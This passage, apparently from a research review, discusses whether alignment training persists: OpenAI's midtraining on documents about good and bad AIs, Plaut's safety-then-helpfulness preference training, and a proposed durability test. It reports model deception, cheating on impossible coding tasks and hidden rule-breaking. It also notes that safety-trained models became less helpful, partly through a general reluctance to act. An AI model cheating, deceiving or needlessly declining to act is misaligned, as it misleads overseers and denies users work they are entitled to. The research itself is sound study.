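OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* studies the same question with a stronger model and more realistic tests. Midtraining is a stage between general pretraining and post-training. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples, a second on the same amount of their bad examples, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without safety training that might hide the effect of the examples.

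On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the original study. On chat tests, which included deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT traffic, the models trained on the two sets of documents mostly scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On agentic tests, which covered hidden rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

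In one chat test, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs was better aligned than the one trained on documents about good ones. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may make alignment more salient to the model. If so, some of the benefit that researchers attribute to good examples could come from the documents' subject alone, so copies of the model trained on bad examples are a useful control.

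These results don't contradict Tice and colleagues, who tested only multiple-choice questions, but they limit what a developer can expect. The OpenAI researchers say the effects tend to disappear with reasoning training. Yet on the familiar questions, some of the difference survived that training, so much of the failure on other tests probably occurred because those tests are less like the documents. Chat and agentic scores from just before the reasoning training would show how large the effect was in those settings.

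The test covered only one kind of document. Training on Minder and colleagues' first-person reflections produced an advantage that lasted through chemistry training, but they too measured values with multiple-choice questions. They describe persistence through reinforcement learning as an open problem.

### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

Plaut found more lasting protection, and found it in agentic tasks. He took four of the open models that had acted too hastily, trained them with direct preference optimisation to prefer safer sequences of actions, and then trained them to prefer more helpful ones. Let S be the safety score after the first stage alone, H the score after helpfulness training alone and SH the score after both in that order. The share of the safety gain that persists is

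$$\text{persistence} = \frac{SH - H}{S - H}$$

If S were 2.5, H 1.0 and SH 2.26, persistence would be (2.26 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0), or 84%, which is the figure Plaut reports for the real models.

This is encouraging because the second stage had no safety reward and its data didn't favour safe actions. But direct preference optimisation penalises moving away from a reference model, which in the second stage was the safety-trained model, so a form of KL anchoring remained. Plaut used two penalty strengths, including one weaker than the usual default. A run with no such penalty would show how much of the 84% depends on it.

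Safer models were also less helpful across all the training configurations, with safety accounting for 77% of the variation in helpfulness. Some of the training examples showed behavior that was both safe and helpful, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options, but the models didn't learn to behave that way. The safety that persisted may partly have been a general reluctance to act.

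### What a durability test would need

A sound test would train one copy of a model with the auxiliary objective and another without it, until both perform equally well on the task. It would then drop the objective and train both copies on a second, unrelated task. This second stage should be long enough to change the unprotected copy noticeably, since otherwise both copies would seem to resist change. It should include some reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty and no safety reward. A third copy should get extra ordinary training in place of the objective, because a long run of any training might make behaviour harder to change.

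After each stage, the researchers would ask every copy the same value questions, in plain form and in the formats and subjects of both training sets. They would also run agentic tasks, some that call for care and some that call for refusal, and score the actions as well as the text. Someone who had no part in choosing the protective data should choose some of the contexts.

The sample also has to be large enough to catch rare failures. If a model gives misaligned answers 0.4% of the time under some cue, a test with 100 answers has about a two-in-three chance of containing none. With 800 answers, the chance falls to about 4%. Results for individual questions matter too, because they can differ from the average. In the mixtures of insecure code and benign data, the average rate under the coding cue rose steadily with the share of bad data, but the rate on some questions peaked at an intermediate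 share and then fell.

Finally, the researchers should measure how quickly a little safety data restores whatever was lost. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* reports that after fine-tuning weakens a model's safe behaviour, the model relearns it much faster than it first learned it. Two models with equally poor scores could therefore differ greatly in how quickly they recover, and a provider who can retrain between customers may care more about that speed than about the size of the drop.
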